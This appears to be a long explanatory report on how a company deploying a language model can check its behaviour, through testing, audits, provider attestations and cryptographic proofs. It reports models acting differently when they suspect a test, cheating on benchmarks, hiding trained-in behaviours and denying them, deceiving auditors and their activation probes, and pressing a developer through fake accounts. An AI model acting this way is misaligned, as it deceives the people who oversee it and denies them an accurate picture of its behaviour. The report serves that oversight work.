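$$f = a f_1 + (1-a) f_0.$$

Suppose the insurer finds 12 bad drafts in 3,000 trials, a rate of 0.4 percent. If awareness of testing has no effect, it should expect about 4,000 bad drafts a month. But if the model never fails when it suspects a test, and never suspects one in production, the production rate is $f/(1-a)$, where $f$ is the failure rate in the trials and $a$ is the share of trials in which the model suspects a test. With $a = 0.43$ that is 0.7 percent, or 7,000 bad drafts a month, and with $a = 0.96$ it is 10 percent, or 100,000. Neither value of $a$ comes from claims work, and the second is very pessimistic because it assumes that any passing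 suspicion is enough to prevent a bad draft. Still, the insurer's test result is compatible with all three monthly figures.

Experiments show that a model's awareness of being tested can have a large effect on its behavior. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behavior and injecting it reduced that behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a method open to any API customer, which is to add a line to the start of a prompt telling the model that the environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behavior. In one environment designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent with the added line, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

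This work took a few days and covered a single environment, and its author calls it very tentative. It still casts some doubt on Fable 5.2's scores elsewhere. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time in the same author's wider benchmark, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5. But it did cheat on a control task that had exploitable flaws and wasn't built as a trap. A good score on a public cheating benchmark may partly reflect how well a model detects traps.

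OpenAI has evidence that safety evaluations can also make models look less safe than they are. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do, and compared evaluations with similar decisions in production. All six models did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling it the evaluation's objective shifted results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. The gap was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong guess about the objective.

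These findings are compatible. A model that treats a prompt as a test may try to do whatever it predicts the test will reward. It may be unusually honest if it predicts that the test measures honesty, or continue despite a warning if it predicts that the test measures task completion. The insurer therefore cannot apply a standard correction to the model's measured failure rate, because it doesn't know the direction or size of the error.

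A company also can't rely on the model to reveal when it recognizes a test. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol expressed awareness of an alignment evaluation in 16 percent of samples, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the trade publication Forkast. The drop could mean that the newer model recognizes tests less often, or only that it mentions them less often. The second explanation is plausible, since AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI tested this only under explicit instructions and gave no figure for ordinary use. Most API customers also see only a summary of the reasoning.

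Even experts with far more access can disagree about why a model's behavior improved. During a UK AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later experiments. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated.

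Bad results are easier to interpret. In reconstructions of the incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found its justifications invalid. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model appears to think the setting is simulated. The insurer should likewise take an invented exclusion seriously even if the model also remarked that the claim looked artificial.

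### Replaying real traffic

Testers can reduce the problem by making the test look like ordinary work. OpenAI describes such a method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The method takes conversations from a recent deployment, removes identifying details, keeps the opening context, and has a new model continue from there. The prompts contain no obvious trap because real users wrote them. Different kinds of requests also appear in roughly the same proportions as they will after release, which hand-written tests can't guarantee.

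The insurer can do this on a small scale. Before moving to a new version, it could replay 3,000 of last month's claims through that version and have handlers grade the drafts. After the move, it could have them grade 3,000 drafts from production. Suppose the replay had 0 bad drafts and the production sample had 12. If the true rates were equal and the claims similar, all 12 would fall in the production sample only about once in 4,000 times, so the insurer would have reason to distrust the replay. However, an easier mix of claims in the replay could produce the same pattern. Close agreement between the two samples would be moderately reassuring, because test awareness would go unnoticed only if it affected both equally.

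Agents are harder to replay because their tools have to respond. If the new version looks up a policy that the old one never requested, the log won't contain the result. The insurer could run the tool on a copy of the database as it stood that day. Otherwise, an error or unexpected change can make the model suspect that it is being tested. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, a discussion of OpenAI's method, such surprises seem to trigger this suspicion in real use too. It also reports that suspicion was lower in simulation than in deployment when the simulation did not involve tools. A model that suspects a test is therefore not necessarily in one, and the pessimistic calculation above overstates the danger because it assumes that the model never suspects a test in production.

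Replays also test only the inputs in the recorded traffic, so a replay of last month's traffic will miss any trigger that no claimant used that month.

### The case for access to internals

Casper and colleagues argue that these weaknesses come with input-output access and that rigorous audits need more access. They give several reasons. There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses tend to miss backdoors and other failures outside the usual tests. Auditors also can't study components separately, such as the model without its input filter. And a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while still relying on biased reasoning.

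An auditor with the weights can also use gradients, which measure how a small change to an input affects the output, to guide the search for inputs that cause bad outputs. The auditor can examine the model's activations for signs of knowledge or goals that its answers don't show, and fine-tune the model to find out whether it has dormant harmful abilities. Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access to training data, source code, internal test results and similar records, which helps auditors decide where to look.

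In 2021, while lobbying over the EU AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input-output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. Their paper shows convincingly that internal access lets auditors use more methods, but how much those methods improve an actual audit is a separate question.

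### AuditBench

To test this, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one group of models gives only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic, and another subtly favors Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions.

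The researchers taught each behavior to four models, using either sample conversations that demonstrate it or invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models to deny the behavior, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Models that had learned from documents confessed on about 51 percent of test prompts before the denial training and on about 2 percent after the stronger method, according to a post on the benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues.

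The investigator was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which had to identify the hidden behavior. It could always set system prompts and hold conversations with the target model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one additional tool. At the end it listed ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It made 16 attempts on each target model in each configuration.

| Investigator's access | Success rate | Available through a closed API? |
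|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with automated prompts | 58.0% | Only if the API continues raw text |
| Writing the user's next message, with automated prompts | 53.2% | Only if the customer controls the chat format |
| Prefilling, with automated prompts | 51.6% | Only if the customer can start the answer |
| Plain chat | 35.5% | Yes |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated test tool | 30.9% | Yes |
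| Steering the activations toward honesty | 22.3% | No |

The three best tools all take the model out of its usual role. In text completion, the model continues a passage without any chat format. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer, which it then has to continue. In user persona sampling, the model writes the next message as though it were the user. A second AI model generated many varied prompts for each technique. Without that help, the techniques did no better than plain chat, largely because the investigator seldom used them well. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without the second model's help, the investigator never tried it.

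User persona sampling, which has a model write user messages, can expose a trigger without the auditor searching for it. The models that favor Anthropic's researchers invented users who mentioned working at Anthropic, because such users had featured in their training. The investigator tried those messages, noticed the flattering answers, and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. It rarely found the behavior through plain chat, and none of the tools that use activations helped.

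These results seem to count against Casper and colleagues' argument. Every tool that used activations did worse overall than the best black-box tool. Compared with plain chat, these tools raised the average success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

But an auditor with the weights can do everything a black-box auditor can, so extra access can lower the score only if the auditor uses it badly, as Haiku 4.5 apparently did. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and Haiku wasted time investigating them. AuditBench also didn't include gradient-guided attacks or fine-tuning, which are central to the argument for white-box access. Its results are better evidence that current interpretability tools are hard to use than that weights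 have little value. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

### How far the result carries over

The comparison among black-box methods matters more to the insurer, because it may not have access to the best ones. Providers were already restricting them by early 2026. Anthropic's API rejected prefilled answers for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. OpenAI's older completions endpoint accepted raw text, but only for old models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, and its chat interface had no true equivalent of prefilling. Many hosts of open-weight models offered both prefilling and raw-text completion. Support can differ between versions from one provider, so a deployer needs to check the documentation for its exact model. Without these features, it is limited to something close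 to AuditBench's plain chat, which had a success rate of about one in three.

Even that figure may not apply to a commercial model. The researchers planted each behavior through narrow fine-tuning, which they note may leave clearer traces than behavior that develops gradually throughout training. Text completion with automated prompts succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on models that had learned from documents and, by implication, in only about 31 percent of runs on models that had learned from demonstrations. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a real hidden behavior would resemble. However, Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger investigator might get more out of every tool.

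The investigator also knew that there was something to find. The insurer doesn't, so it needs to know what an unsuccessful search is worth. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model has some hidden behavior, and that an audit would find it 35.5 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability falls to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.645}{0.10 \times 0.645 + 0.90} \approx 6.7\%.$$

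With the 58.0 percent tool, it would fall to about 4.5 percent. Either audit may be worth its price, but neither comes close to ruling out the behavior. False alarms would also be a practical problem, because AuditBench allowed ten guesses, at least nine of which could be wrong, and somebody at the insurer would have to investigate them all.

### Models that mislead the auditor

AuditBench's models had learned to deny their behavior, but they had no instructions for defeating a particular audit method. Daniels, Moodley and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception*, tested models with such instructions. They used two models that each keep a secret, one about the user's gender and the other about a hidden instruction. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote system prompts to help each of them deceive a specific audit method. It had up to 100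 attempts and saw the result of each.

The researchers tested this against prefilling, user persona sampling and two methods that read activations. Accuracy fell in all six combinations of model and method. In five of them, the auditor was as confident as before, so it had settled on a wrong answer rather than just failing to find the secret. The models mostly kept their hidden behavior throughout. In one case the prompt changed the activations in a way that misled the auditor, which the researchers describe as the first documented example of its kind. A second AI model then searched for better prefills to reveal the secret. This search had worked on the original models, but it failed on the deceptive ones.

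This weakens the case for relying on activations to check a dishonest model, but it doesn't show that current commercial models deceive auditors this way. The deceptive strategies came from outside the target model, after repeated feedback, whereas a real model would probably have to succeed without practice. The study also used only one model for each activation method, and the auditors were models with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

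Each audit also judged one answer at a time. Daniels and colleagues expect deception to be harder to sustain when an auditor asks many questions, uses several methods and compares the results. An API customer can do some of this. For example, the insurer could ask about the same policy clause in a claim, an appeal and a training exercise for new handlers, then check whether the answers contradict each other.

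## What provider attestations and outside audits add

The insurer's own tests leave several of its questions open, so it will probably also ask the provider for documents. Many of these are provider attestations, formal statements by the provider about its model or service, which may or may not be backed by an outside audit. They can cover facts that no API customer can observe, such as how long a server keeps patients' data. A document's value as evidence depends mainly on who examined what, and when.

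| Document | Who examines what | Period it covers | Questions it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The provider's staff, sometimes with outside testers, test a model they have full access to | Mostly the weeks before release | General behavior, safeguards |
| Model documentation | The provider describes its own versions, settings and features | Until the next edit | Configuration, announced changes |
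| Contract warranty | Nobody has to examine anything, because the provider is making a promise | The contract's term | Whatever the contract names |
| Security audit report, such as SOC 2 | An accounting firm inspects policies, systems and samples of records | One date, or typically three to twelve months | Data handling |
| Management-system certificate, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body inspects policies, responsibilities and records | Usually three years, with yearly checks | Whether the provider has a process for managing AI risks |
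| Outside assessment | A specialist evaluator tests the model or reviews the company's evidence | Days to months | Dangerous capabilities, sometimes behavior |

None of these normally establishes that the insurer's bill is correct or that the named model answered a particular claim.

### Reading a system card

Published test results may not apply to the version of a model that a customer uses. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 covers the version released that month, but by December Anthropic had reached Fable 5.2. Results can differ between such versions. Gray Swan's cheating scores for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 were ten percentage points apart.

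The card also covers Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. Its evidence about what the weights do, such as Mythos 5's false claims to have tested its own work, probably applies to Fable 5 too, but its evidence about how often Mythos 5 refuses requests does not.

Safety classifiers make the benchmark scores harder to apply. Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent on the command-line benchmark, but 20.9 percent of the trials finished on Opus 4.8. Those trials would fail for a customer who has not turned on fallback, so the score would be between 63.4 and 79.1 percent. The low end assumes that Opus 4.8 succeeded in every trial it finished (84.3 − 20.9). The high end assumes that all the failed trials, 15.7 percent of the total, were among those that fell back, so Opus 4.8 succeeded in only 5.2 percent of the total (84.3 − 5.2). Neither figure gives the refusal rate for medical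 notes, where the "bio" classifier matters more.

Another difference is the hidden system prompt that Anthropic adds to the insurer's tool requests. The insurer can't compare it with the instructions used in a benchmark run.

The insurer may also reach the model through a cloud platform that serves it from a particular region. A system card describes a model, so it would not show a fault in one data center or an update on one platform. In the log-probability study, GPT-4o seemed to change on Azure while OpenAI's own endpoints stayed the same.

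The insurer could ask the provider to state in writing which version, region, classifiers and added instructions its account gets, and which of these the system card's tests used. If the provider won't answer, the card is evidence about a product closely related to the one the insurer uses. It may still contain useful admissions, because a provider has little reason to invent an unflattering fact about itself. For example, Anthropic disclosed its hidden safeguard on Fable 5 in the system card.

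### Security audits and data handling

Audits are most useful for data handling. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, the procedures and technical measures meant to protect customers' data. A Type I report covers the design of those controls on one date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months, so this type is much better evidence that the provider deletes data when it promises to.

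Every SOC 2 report covers security, but confidentiality and privacy are optional. The insurer should check that the report includes them and covers the API product and region the insurer uses. A report can also leave out subcontractors, such as the cloud company that hosts the servers. If requests pass through a gateway, the insurer needs evidence about the gateway too, because it could keep copies even if the provider doesn't.

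Auditors usually work from samples. If a provider fails to delete one record in a hundred and the auditor checks 25 deletions, the chance that all 25 look correct is $0.99^{25} \approx 0.78$. If all 25 do, the report would be clean even though about 10,000 of every million records reported as deleted still existed. Auditors also check the software that performs the deletion, which can give more assurance than the sample, but a clean opinion covers the provider's controls and doesn't guarantee that every record was deleted.

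Another optional part of SOC 2, processing integrity, concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. An auditor could in principle trace a sample of the insurer's billed requests through the provider's serving logs to see which weights produced the responses. This would give direct evidence of whether the provider had substituted another model, and the same logs would contain the true number of reasoning tokens. A typical SOC 2 report does not include this test, so a large customer would have to negotiate for it.

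To issue a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, a certification body checks that the provider has policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling AI risks, and that it follows them. The body doesn't certify individual models, so the provider can release several during the certificate's three years without a fresh audit of each one. The certificate has some value as evidence that somebody at the provider is responsible for investigating complaints, but it can't replace testing the model.

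### The cost of a false statement

A warranty lets the insurer claim damages if the provider's promises turn out to be false. In the contract, the provider might promise to answer every request with a named version at a stated precision, and to give 30 days' notice of any change. The insurer first has to prove the breach, usually with the same statistical tests as before.

Contracts also commonly cap damages, often at about a year's fees. At Fable 5's launch price, the insurer's 3.3 billion output tokens a month would cost $165,000, so a cap of one year's fees would be about $2 million. Suppose a dishonest provider could save $600,000 a year by answering with a cheaper model. If capped damages were the only penalty, the provider could expect to profit as long as its chance of having to pay the full cap was below 30 percent.

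A large provider has less temptation to cheat than this suggests. Proven fraud would damage its business with every other customer, and many legal systems don't let a company use a liability cap to protect itself when the fraud is deliberate. An anonymous reseller has less to lose on both counts.

The insurer can use its contract to shift the burden of proof to the provider, which is the only party with the evidence. The contract could require the provider to keep its serving logs for a year and to open them to an agreed auditor if the insurer's tests indicate a problem. It could also state that a breach is presumed if the logs are missing.

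### Access for outside evaluators

Some evaluators get access that no customer has. Charnock and colleagues say that how good an evaluation can be depends on information and time, as well as on where the access falls between black-box and white-box. The information can cover training data, deployment settings, internal test results and safeguards, for example. The time ranges from no access before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

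Charnock and colleagues combine these into three levels:

- **AL1** is black-box access with minimal information, which may be enough for a minor update to an existing model.
- **AL2** is grey-box access with substantial information, for a release with much stronger capabilities.
- **AL3** is white-box access with comprehensive information, for a step change in capabilities or when the decision to release depends on the result.

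A customer who reads an outside evaluation should check how much access the evaluators had and for how many days. A week of black-box testing that found no dangerous behavior is much weaker evidence than a month of testing with access to the weights that found none. But more access doesn't always make the result more relevant to a customer. Evaluators often test a model with its classifiers off to find out the worst it could do, while the customer uses it with them on.

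Providers restrict access partly for security. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and inspect its classifiers may learn how to defeat them, and an evaluator who works for several companies could carry know-how between them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes these risks in a report for RUSI, a British defense and security think tank. The report, which Google supported, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and covers only closed models.

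Hurel and colleagues list seven risks: model theft, reconstruction of a model's capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that persists after it should have ended. They use a matrix to rate how severe each risk is for six types of access, from ordinary queries to access to the computing infrastructure. Their remedies follow established security principles. Evaluators get only the access and data they need, for a limited time, and everyone plans on the assumption that a breach will happen. They assign each measure to the developer, the evaluator or both.

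Providers have a legitimate reason to be cautious about giving outside evaluators access, because an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole one of its API keys and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. The stolen key worked only for public models, the May attempt failed, and METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. It still treated both as near-misses and spent more on security.

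According to Hurel and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, describes three functions for outside assessments. Assessors can confirm that a developer's own evaluations are sound, test its safety claims with independent methods, or supply skills and staff that the developer lacks. These functions complement the developer's internal process, and none involves checking for customers that the model they receive is the one the assessors saw.

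### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access." It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that information and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

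METR's first big question was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. That question is not on the insurer's list, but the case shows how much of what it learns a well-placed auditor can share with readers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending on October 29. The team conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

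They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

The main published measurement is an index that combines many benchmark scores. After October 2025 it rose at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how hard the tasks are give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. The published numbers are compatible with a doubling but also with smaller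 or larger increases, so the conclusion depends partly on evidence that METR could not publish.

METR also saw the private version of a risk report that Anthropic published in August. In Brinsa's comparison of the two, the public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2," while the private one gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

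If the factor was 1.97, the public statement was literally true but understated the acceleration, because a reader could equally have taken it to mean 1.2. Similarly, a provider that promises an error rate "below 1 percent" might have measured 0.1 percent or 0.97 percent, so it is better for the insurer to ask for the measurement and its uncertainty.

Understatement matters more when a provider has set itself a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models as of July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review appeared on November 5, almost four months after July 15. If progress had doubled in speed, it would have advanced in that time by nearly eight months at the old rate.

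### What a reader can check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. The assessment explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

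Readers can therefore see where the gaps are and check whether the published estimates support the conclusion, but they cannot check the redacted evidence or how well METR interpreted it. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too. Readers also cannot find out whether METR missed something important because Anthropic did not show it to them. According to Brinsa, METR got more access than it expected, but Anthropic could decline individual requests.

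METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work and judged the redactions justified on balance. But Brinsa writes that a year later, in November 2026, METR recorded Anthropic's reasons for the redactions without endorsing them and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal."

A committee of the British parliament has tried to get the missing evidence. On December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give it the unredacted report because the omitted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and said Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. Anthropic has seen all the evidence, so its agreement lends those conclusions some support, but only modest support because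 Anthropic is the company under review.

The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day. He recognised the case for not publishing the material but argued that this didn't prevent confidential disclosure to parliament, and asked for a private copy by December 11. His distinction is a good one, because Anthropic's reason for secrecy applies to competitors, and a committee that kept the material confidential would not be passing it to them. But every additional reader increases the risk of a leak.

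An earlier review shows why the evidence is worth seeing even when the conclusion is right. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but later evaluations and the absence of any public case of the model automating a key field had persuaded it.

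### Independence and payment

Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used for data analysis. METR's *Updates* lists about $71 million in funding commitments over six months of 2026, so the organisation doesn't seem to need fees from the companies it reviews. It is financially more independent than the accounting firms that write SOC 2 reports, which the provider normally pays for. But accountants have professional rules on conflicts of interest and can lose their licenses for breaking them.

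In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR would fail an accountant's standard of independence. The post quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

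METR's published work is some evidence against the worry about bias. METR called the support for one Anthropic report inadequate and thought another should have given a higher-sounding figure. A small team can also find real problems. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The objection about authority is stronger. METR can publish a critical conclusion, but it can't compel Anthropic to hand over a document, delay a release or compensate anyone. An evaluator who wants to be invited back also has a reason to be tactful.

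Greater independence would not give auditors established standards to apply. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues in a personal capacity that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because they rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Unlike an accountant applying agreed rules to a set of accounts, an evaluator of AI risk has to use judgment. Cotra thinks that safety standards can't develop if outsiders have to trust that judgment without seeing the evidence.

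This objection is weaker for the insurer's narrower questions, such as whether a server loaded the named weights or whether a bill matches a token log. These questions have definite answers, which a competent auditor could report without revealing any trade secret. Such an audit would need much less judgment than METR's, and redaction would remove less from the published result.

### How much providers publish

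Public disclosure still matters because any customer can use it without a contract or special access. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly lead to information being shared privately instead of published.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much major developers disclose. The latest edition scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average score fell to 40, from 58 in the previous edition (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Part of the fall may come from changes in the index itself, since the researchers made several indicators stricter and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) also includes new indicators, some of them on how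 developers acquire data. The two averages don't measure the same thing, but an average of 40 still means that a typical company failed to satisfy most of the indicators.

The December 2025 edition of the index is already old for a buyer. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), it scored Anthropic on Claude 4, OpenAI on o3 and Google on Gemini 2.5. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted their own transparency reports, while the index team compiled those for Anthropic and five other companies. The score measures how much a company discloses, so the insurer would still have to check whether the disclosures are true and apply to the service it uses.

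## Hardware and cryptographic proof of which model ran

A provider can publish accurate documents about one model and still use a different one for the insurer's claims. To rule this out, the insurer needs evidence that connects a particular draft to particular weights. Hardware attestation provides a report, signed by a chip, of which software is running on that chip. A proof of inference is a cryptographic proof that a model fixed in advance produced the draft. Both methods need a way to identify the model without revealing its weights.

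### Commitments

A commitment is a short value that fixes some data in advance without revealing it. The simplest kind applies a cryptographic hash function $H$ to the weights $W$ and a secret random number $r$:

$$c = H(r, W).$$

The provider publishes the hash $c$ and keeps the random number $r$ and the weights $W$ secret. If it changes a single weight, the hash no longer matches, and finding different weights with the same 256-bit hash would take around $2^{128}$ steps. Because outsiders don't know $r$, they can't test guesses about the weights, for example by hashing a well-known open model to see whether the provider is secretly reselling it. Proof systems usually arrange the weights in a Merkle tree, as CoIn does with token fingerprints, so that the provider can prove facts about one piece at a time.

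For a closed model, the commitment identifies a set of weights but doesn't show whether they belong to Claude Fable 5 or to a cheaper model. It is still much more useful than the text in a `model` field, because the provider cannot reuse it for other weights. Suppose Anthropic printed a commitment in a system card, and an outside evaluator confirmed that it matched the weights the evaluator had tested. A later proof against the same commitment would show that the insurer's draft came from the same weights as the evaluator's results.

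*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes an identifier that commits the provider to the number formats, the hidden prompts and the rule for choosing tokens, as well as the weights. A change to any of these produces a new identifier, so the insurer would not have to infer the change from the model's answers. But the design hides what changed, so the insurer could not tell from the identifier whether the provider had altered the weights or only a prompt.

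A provider can publish a commitment to one model and still serve another. Showing that a particular answer came from the committed model requires evidence from hardware or a cryptographic proof.

### Hardware attestation

Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a machine that the processor isolates from everything else on it, including the operating system and its administrators. For a language model, the process would work roughly like this:

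1. The provider loads its serving software into the protected environment.
2. The hardware hashes the software as it loads. This hash is called the measurement. The software then hashes the weights and refuses to start unless they match the published commitment.
3. The insurer sends a fresh random number. The chip returns a report that contains the measurement, the random number and an encryption key, all signed with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
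4. The insurer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, confirms that the random number is its own (so the report isn't an old one), and compares the measurement with the value it expects.
5. The insurer encrypts its claims with the key from the report. Only the measured software can read them, so the answers have to come from that software.

Unlike a statistical test of the answers, hardware attestation covers every request sent over the encrypted connection. It can also help with data retention, because the provider's staff cannot keep copies of claims if the measured software has no function for storing them.

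The slowdown from this protection is fairly small. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without protection. With one request at a time, protection cut throughput from 117 to 99 tokens a second, or 15 percent. With 64 requests at once, which is closer to a commercial service, throughput fell from 971 to 943, less than 3 percent. The wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. Zhou and colleagues cite measurements on the same generation of chips in which the overhead was below 7 percent for most queries and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. If a provider needed 3 percent more chips and passed the cost on in full, the insurer's $165,000 monthly bill for output tokens would rise by about $5,000.

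Scaling up may be harder than one would expect from these percentages. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that large models don't fit in the memory of a single protected environment and run across many chips, not all of which support protection. Song adds that attestation designed for particular Nvidia chips doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

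The insurer still has to trust several parties. Cai and colleagues write that the method replaces trust in the provider's honesty with trust in the hardware manufacturer's integrity. A measurement is only a hash, so somebody also has to read the source code and confirm that it produces that hash. Software that served the model but weakened its answers on certain topics, as Anthropic briefly planned for Fable 5, would still pass attestation if nobody had read the relevant lines.

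Physical access is the most serious weakness of attestation, because the company under suspicion often controls the building that houses the servers. In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker could place an inexpensive device between a server's processor and its memory and recover secret keys, including one that signs attestation reports. With that key, the attacker can produce a valid report for software that never ran. Chip makers generally don't promise to stop such attacks. An attestation report is therefore strong evidence when the potential attacker is a remote intruder or a dishonest administrator, but weaker evidence when it is a determined owner of the hardware.

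Some companies already run such services. Zhou and colleagues give the example of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which combines attestation with published software images and keeps no user data after a request. AWS and Google Cloud rent protected environments, so a deployer could run an open model in one. For a closed model, the provider has to turn on the protection and let customers check the attestation reports. None of the response fields the insurer receives today contains such a report.

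### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that some weights matching the commitment $c$ turn prompt $x$ into answer $y$. The provider sends a proof with the answer, and the insurer checks it on an ordinary computer. No chip maker is involved, and the weights stay secret.

It may seem odd that anyone could check a huge calculation without repeating it. Matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of a model's work, shows how this is possible. To check a claimed product $Y = WX$, choose a random vector $v$ and test whether

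$$Yv = W(Xv).$$

For two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, computing the product the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while this test takes three million. A wrong $Y$ passes the test with probability at most $1/p$, where $p$ is the number of values each entry of $v$ can take. Zero-knowledge systems use related random tests on committed numbers that the verifier never sees.

The provider has to turn every step of the model into equations and commit to the intermediate values. Some steps, such as the one that converts scores into probabilities, have no simple equation, so these systems use large lookup tables for them. Wang (2026) estimates in *NanoZK* that a single proof for the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, would involve more than a billion constraints.

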